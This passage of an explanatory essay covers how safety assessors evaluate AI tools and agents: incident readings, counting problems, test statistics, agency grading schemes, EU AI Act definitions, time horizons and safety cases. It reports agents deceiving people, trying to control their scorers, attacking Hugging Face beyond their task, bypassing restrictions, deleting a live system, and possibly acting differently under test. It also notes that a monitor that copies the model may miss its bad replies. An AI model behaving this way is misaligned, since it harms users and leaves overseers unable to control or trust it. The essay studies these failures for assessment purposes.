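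Whether the agents thought they were acting in the real world also matters. A pilot who crashes a flight simulator on purpose has not decided to kill anybody. Similarly, if an agent believed that the people it tried to deceive were part of the exercise, it still chose to deceive, but not to deceive real people. AISI's evidence on what the agents believed is mixed so far.

### Evidence that would separate the readings

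The three readings predict different results if someone reruns the tests under different conditions. The table lists these predictions, which are inferences from the readings and not findings.

| Change | An objective with poor limits | A faulty test | An aim that nobody gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the limits explicitly | Breaches mostly stop | Little change if the task is still impossible | Breaches continue, perhaps better hidden |
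| Make the task solvable as intended | Breaches continue where they are easier | Breaches mostly stop | Breaches continue where they serve the aim |
| Set an unrelated task | Any breaches serve the new task | No breaches if the set-up is sound | The system seeks the same outcome as before |

The last row is the most informative. In the maze, researchers moved the cheese, and the network still went to the corner. Nobody has published a comparable test of the agents in these incidents. If agents with many different tasks kept trying to control the scorer, even when they had an easy and permitted way to pass, "get a good mark" would describe their goal better than the task in their instructions.

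Such reruns need not be very large. Mythos 5 crossed the line in 9 of its 43 runs. If AISI repeated the test with the limits stated and the true rate were unchanged, ten runs without a breach would happen by luck about 10 per cent of the time, and 20 would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. This assumes that the runs are independent. In the original test they were not, because some agents used material that earlier ones had left behind.

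A rerun can show what a system pursues, but investigators need the training records to find out how it came to pursue it. If training gave high marks to agents that passed by cheating, the scoring was faulty and the agents learned what their makers rewarded, even if unintentionally. If cheating was never rewarded and the agents still came to pursue high marks for their own sake, the case would be much closer to CoinRun, where "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward during training.

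The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The researchers would investigate what motives lay behind the behaviour, how those motives arose from training and the conditions of use, and whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances.

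### How far to trust the counts

According to the column in Mint, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted more than 1,600 reported incidents in 2026 in which AI systems ignored instructions, bypassed safeguards or otherwise acted against their users' intentions. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44, as The Decoder reports. The two figures are compatible because they come from different sources. METR worked with four companies and used private information about their most capable internal models, while the think tank counts reports from the wider world.

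There is no agreed unit for counting these cases. A database could record AISI's case as one incident, ten runs or 19 actions, and AISI says most of the actions came from a single line of activity by one agent. The Hugging Face attack could be counted as one incident or 700. A total that mixes these units can rise sharply because of a single episode.

The counts also don't take into account how many tasks people gave agents. If people gave agents a million tasks one year and 1,000 went wrong, and gave them three million the next year and 2,000 went wrong, the number of incidents would have doubled while the rate fell by a third. The number matters more to anyone harmed, but we need the rate to judge whether systems are becoming more inclined to break limits. Even the rate would mislead if people had started to give agents harder tasks and wider access.

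An incident is reported only if someone notices it and chooses to disclose it. AISI discovered its incident through general security monitoring that wasn't designed to watch the test, and is now checking past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did. A company that looks carefully and reports honestly will therefore have more reported incidents than one that does neither. Press attention after July has probably also led people to report things they would have ignored in the spring.

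So the counts are decent evidence that this behaviour happens outside the laboratory, but they don't reliably show how common it is or how fast it is growing. They are even weaker evidence about goals, because they count a model that misread an unclear instruction the same as one that understood a clear instruction and disregarded it.

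## What safety assessors can conclude from calling a system a tool or an agent

Safety assessors, who may be engineers at the company that built a system, independent testers or regulators, have to decide whether the system is safe enough to use long before anyone has settled what goals it has, if any. Knowing whether it is a tool or an agent helps them choose which questions to ask, but they still have to test the system to get the answers.

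### What to check in a tool and in an agent

An assessor checks a tool against a stated use. If a company wants a language model to draft replies to customers, the assessor gives it past messages and checks whether the drafts are accurate and polite. She also has to consider the people who will act on the drafts, because a clerk who approves 400 of them a day may stop reading them. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which people in an emergency followed a robot into further danger, apparently because they trusted its designers.

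Now suppose the same model can send the replies itself, with an instruction to clear the backlog by Friday. All the earlier checks still apply, but the instruction doesn't cover a customer who threatens to sue or a mail server that refuses the login. Closing every message unanswered would also clear the backlog. The assessor needs to know what the system tends to do in situations its instructions don't cover. She can test this by leaving instructions incomplete, blocking the permitted route, or leaving an easier forbidden one open. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so when many of their tasks turned out to be impossible, and checking only their answers would have missed the attack.

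Safety assessors have reason to ask how a system might influence its users even if it is a tool. Chan and colleagues warn that even a simple predictive program can learn to shift its users' interests, as a system that recommends articles can.

Calling a system an agent doesn't make its makers any less responsible. Some critics call AI agency a myth that hides the people behind the machine. Chan and colleagues share this worry but still use the word "agent". They compare the makers to employers, who can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm. They also argue that anyone who thinks software can never be an agent will find it hard to notice how much control people are handing over to it. Both sides want to hold the same people responsible, so an assessor can do that without deciding whether the system is an agent.

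### What a clean test record can show

Suppose the assessor picks 3,000 messages at random from the kind the drafting model will meet, and finds no serious errors in its replies. If the model's true rate of serious errors is p, and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − p)^3000

For p = 0.1 per cent this comes to 0.0497, so a model with that error rate would get a clean record only about one time in twenty, and a worse model less often still. She can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.1 per cent. Dividing three by the number of clean tests gives approximately the same limit.

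This is a good result, but it is still consistent with 1,000 serious errors in a million messages. She would need about three million clean tests to bring the limit down to one in a million. A single error among the 3,000 would raise the limit to about 0.16 per cent.

The tests also have to be independent. If her tests were 300 messages, each reworded ten times, and the rewording made no difference to the model, she would have evidence from only 300 tests and a limit of 1 per cent. For an agent, she has to decide what counts as one test. If she tested single steps and the limit is 0.1 per cent per step, a 50-step task could still go wrong 4.9 per cent of the time, assuming one bad step spoils the task.

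Most importantly, the limit no longer applies under distribution shift, when new messages differ from the ones she tested. Suppose the company opens a branch in Lisbon, and half of its next million messages are in Portuguese, which she never tested. The limit is still about 500 errors for the half that resembles her tests, but it doesn't cover the other half, which could contain anywhere from zero to 500,000 errors. The model may well work fine in Portuguese, but she would have to test it to find out.

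Agents are harder to test because they help create the situations they meet. If an agent sends a customer the wrong refund, the customer may send an angry reply unlike anything in the test set. An agent that can recognise a test may also behave differently during it, in which case even a perfectly representative sample of messages would not show how the agent behaves in normal use.

An assessor can also search for failures by sending messages designed to cause them. She can't estimate an error rate this way, because she didn't pick the messages at random. But one failure shows that the problem exists, and she may find it far sooner than she would with random testing.

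### Grading systems by degree

Several researchers have replaced the choice between "tool" and "agent" with grades. Chan and colleagues list four properties that make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: it can achieve a goal without precise instructions on how. (Elsewhere the word means that many policies fit the same training specification.)
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person in between.
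- Goal-directedness: it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predicts far ahead.

Chan and colleagues compare two ways to review the research on a subject. With a search engine, a person types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the review. A more agentic system needs only the subject and does the rest, so the person no longer chooses which papers matter. They call many factory robots autonomous but not agentic, because the robots run for long periods without an operator but affect little beyond the product they are making. The AI Agent Index uses the same four properties.

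Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead give each system a profile that rates it from level 0 to level 5 on four dimensions. Autonomy is how far it can act without outside direction. Efficacy is how much it can affect its surroundings. Goal complexity runs from a single direct aim to many subgoals that the system must balance and order, and at the top level the system also generates its own goals. Generality is the range of tasks it can do.

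Efficacy depends on a system's power and where it operates. A system that can only observe scores 0. Any other system gets 1, 2 or 3 points for its power, plus 0 if it acts in a simulation, 1 if it affects the world through people, or 2 if it acts physically. A weak robot in a real kitchen therefore scores 3 (1 + 2), the same as a program with complete control of a simulated kitchen (3 + 0). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present these levels as rough guides, which seems right, since few people would worry equally about those two systems.

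The table applies both schemes to the Go program AlphaGo and to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (a 2024 Anthropic language model) with software tools. The numbers come from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The entries for the first four properties are inferences from the definitions.

| Property | AlphaGo | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | High: its makers set the aim of winning, not the moves | High: a request in ordinary words is enough |
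| Directness of impact | Low: it affects only a game | Moderate: it can operate a browser |
| Goal-directedness | High | Varies with the instruction |
| Long-term planning | High within a game | Moderate within a task |
| Autonomy | 3 | 3 |
| Efficacy | 1 | 3 |
| Goal complexity | 2 | 4 |
| Generality | 1 | 3 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same level of autonomy, but Claude has far more ways to cause harm, so an assessor who looked only at autonomy would miss the difference. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also give ChatGPT-3.5, which could only converse, an efficacy of 2, higher than AlphaGo's, because people act on what a chatbot writes. A tool can therefore rank above an agent in its effect on the world.

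Some of the levels are debatable. AlphaGo chooses every move by itself, but it gets only 3 for autonomy because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical problems. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that their dimensions still need reliable measurements. They also warn that a profile changes when a model gets new software tools, a memory or hundreds of millions of users, so an assessor can't rely on a profile made before such a change.

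More seriously, neither scheme grades whether a system is pursuing the goal its makers intended. The network trained on CoinRun would get the same profile whether it had learned to get the coin or to run right. Its goal was very simple, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that for such an agent it may be enough to compare what it does with its instructions. But the network would have passed that check on every level with the coin in its usual place.

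*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including what actions it may take, how many systems it can reach, and whether anyone can undo what it does. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier. Averaging the scores instead could hide a serious risk. For example, an agent that scores 3 on reversibility and 1 on the other eleven dimensions would average only 1.17, even though its mistakes would be permanent.

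The rule sensibly stops an average from hiding a serious danger, but it is blunt. Long-term memory also scores 3, so a recipe assistant that remembers its user's tastes for years is high-risk even if it does nothing else. Liu and colleagues say that the average helps to separate low from medium risk, but under their rules it never changes the tier, because an agent is low-risk only if every score is 1, and then the average is always 1.

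### Competence and authority

Grades can mix up what a system is able to do with what people allow it to do. Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* instead treats autonomy as a design decision. In its example, the same agent handles the same request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI in the United States, at five levels of user involvement. The model doesn't change, so a capability test would give the same result at every level. To measure autonomy, an assessor would have to record how much user involvement the agent asks for.

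Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply this distinction at the oil company ExxonMobil, where they work. They compare an AI agent to an employee who is fully able to do a job but still needs approval before starting. Their procedure has two scales of five levels and works roughly as follows:

1. Grade what the system can do, from returning a result when someone calls it to running a whole operation.
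2. Treat that grade as the highest level of authority the system could have.
3. Ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, given the possible damage, whether people can undo it, and who would be accountable.
4. If it isn't, reduce the authority until it is. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, redesign the system or don't use it.

At the lowest level of authority, the system does one small task each time a person calls it. At the second, it gives advice. At the third, it acts, but a person must approve its actions, or there must be a way to undo them or limit the damage. At the fourth, people set the goal and the limits but don't supervise the steps, and at the fifth, they set only general policies. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within the first three levels. They would allow a coding agent to save changes to a shared code repository, because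 programmers can restore the old version. An agent that controls a chemical process is different because nobody can undo a reaction.

A model's authority affects how many of its errors reach customers. Suppose the drafting model makes serious errors at the statistical limit of 1,000 in a million replies. If clerks review every draft and catch nine errors in ten, 100 errors reach customers, compared with all 1,000 if the model sends its own replies, even though it is equally competent in both cases. The benefit of review depends on the share of errors clerks catch, which a company should also measure, because tired clerks may catch far fewer than nine in ten.

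An agent's authority also has to be limited by more than its instructions. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. An assessor should therefore find out what each password and software tool would let the agent do if it ignored its instructions. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live system in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage. An agent without access to the live system could not have done that, whatever it had concluded about its task.

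### How EU law draws the line

The EU's AI Act distinguishes AI systems from other software, not tools from agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system, designed to operate with some autonomy, that "infers" from its input how to produce its results, which may be decisions, recommendations, predictions or content. The system may adapt after release but doesn't have to.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a system has some autonomy if it produces an output that no person controlled or specified exactly, even if a person had to type in the input. Nearly every system called a tool meets this standard, except software that people operate entirely by hand.

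The inference requirement excludes many more systems. Recital 12, the Act's explanatory text on the definition, says the capability to infer goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", so systems that run only on rules written by people fall outside the definition. The guidelines give the example of a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a hand-written formula. It can select and play its own moves, so it is an agent on the simple definition, even though it is not an AI system under the Act. The Act does cover a learned spam filter, which is a tool because it only labels messages.

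The boundary is less clear than these examples suggest. The toy spam filter, with its weighted sum and standard formula for probability, uses logistic regression. The guidelines mention logistic regression among traditional methods in a passage about what to exclude, which seems to conflict with their treatment of spam filters. The greenhouse controller searches by listing every schedule and picking the best. The guidelines count "search and optimisation methods" among AI techniques, yet they exclude the chess program, which also searches. Under the guidelines, each system is to be judged by its own characteristics. Because they are not binding, only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such cases.

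In *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties objects to excluding learned systems that do no better than a basic statistical rule. The objection has some merit, because a poor predictor can still harm people who depend on its predictions.

The Act doesn't define "AI agent". ECIJA's *European Commission confirms that AI brokers are subject to RIA* (2026), a law firm's note that translates "agents" as "brokers", reports the European Commission's view that agents can qualify as AI systems in the ordinary way. The Act gives extra duties to makers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Commission says a model's level of autonomy or use of software tools can be decisive in putting it in that group, but calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

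For most other systems, the duties depend on the intended purpose. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft guidelines from 2026 on which systems count as high-risk. Keeping a person involved doesn't stop a system from being high-risk, because it doesn't change what the system is for. A program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter is a tool, and one that uses the same ranking to reject them automatically is an agent, but both serve the same purpose in employment, one of the Act's high-risk areas. The draft also treats linked agents as a single system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting the work among them. The main duties for such uses don't apply until December 2027.

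This approach works well when a provider can say what its system is for. Gardhouse and Oueslati argue that it fits agents badly. For instance, the Act requires accuracy, which assumes there is a correct answer to compare with. An agent that allocates housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so no single allocation is correct. They also say that the Act's idea of robustness concentrates on technical backups and leaves out failures such as a gradually shifting objective.

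An assessor could still test such an agent without a correct answer for each case. She could change only an applicant's name and see whether the allocation changes, or check whether the agent ever spends more than its budget. These tests would find some unacceptable behaviour, but they would not show whether the agent had struck the right balance, which people would first have to define.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

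### Time horizons, a shelved model and safety cases

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, from the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes on half of its attempts, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a comparison of this kind could also measure goal complexity. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put GPT-4's horizon at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's at 214 minutes. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

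To estimate the horizon, METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to its success rate. A simple curve of this kind is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + task length / horizon)

A model with a horizon of 12 hours succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 12 hours. On this curve, it succeeds 80 per cent of the time on three-hour tasks and 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about seven minutes. It fails only once in a thousand tries on tasks of 43 seconds. Real curves have other slopes, and they are unreliable this far from the 50 per cent point. But the example shows why a model with a long horizon can still fail far too often for work that needs to be right nearly every time.

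METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. In May 2026 it could say only that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks don't measure reliably beyond that point.

A time horizon measures competence. Two models could both manage 16-hour tasks even if one stops when it is denied access and the other bypasses the restriction. This difference matters more at longer horizons, because a more competent agent can get further before anyone notices.

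OpenAI appears to have acted on such a difference. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. If the report is right, OpenAI held the model back because of what it tended to do, which a capability score would not have revealed. To judge how serious the problem was, outsiders would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran, how many the model failed, and what it did when it failed.

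OpenAI has also proposed using safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written them for things like nuclear plants and railways. For the agent that answers customers, the company might argue that it can't issue refunds above £50 because it has no access to larger payments, that it rarely goes beyond its instructions in tests, and that a monitor stops most of the bad replies it writes. Each claim needs its own kind of evidence, and a critic can challenge each one separately.

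Assessors also need to check how the claims combine. Suppose that tests limit bad replies to 0.1 per cent, and that the monitor misses one bad reply in ten. Then at most 0.01 per cent of replies are bad and get past the monitor, provided that it misses no more than one in ten of the bad replies the agent actually writes. If the monitor is a copy of the same model, it may make the same mistakes as the agent and miss nearly all of its bad replies, and the limit is then close to 0.1 per cent again. A different kind of monitor would help, perhaps a predictor like Bengio's Scientist AI if someone manages to build one.

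A safety case also lists the conditions it depends on, so the company can see when the case no longer applies. If the company raises the refund limit to £5,000, the first claim fails. If it opens the Lisbon branch, half the messages will fall outside what the tests covered. In either case, somebody has to redo the affected part of the argument before the agent continues, even though the model hasn't changed.
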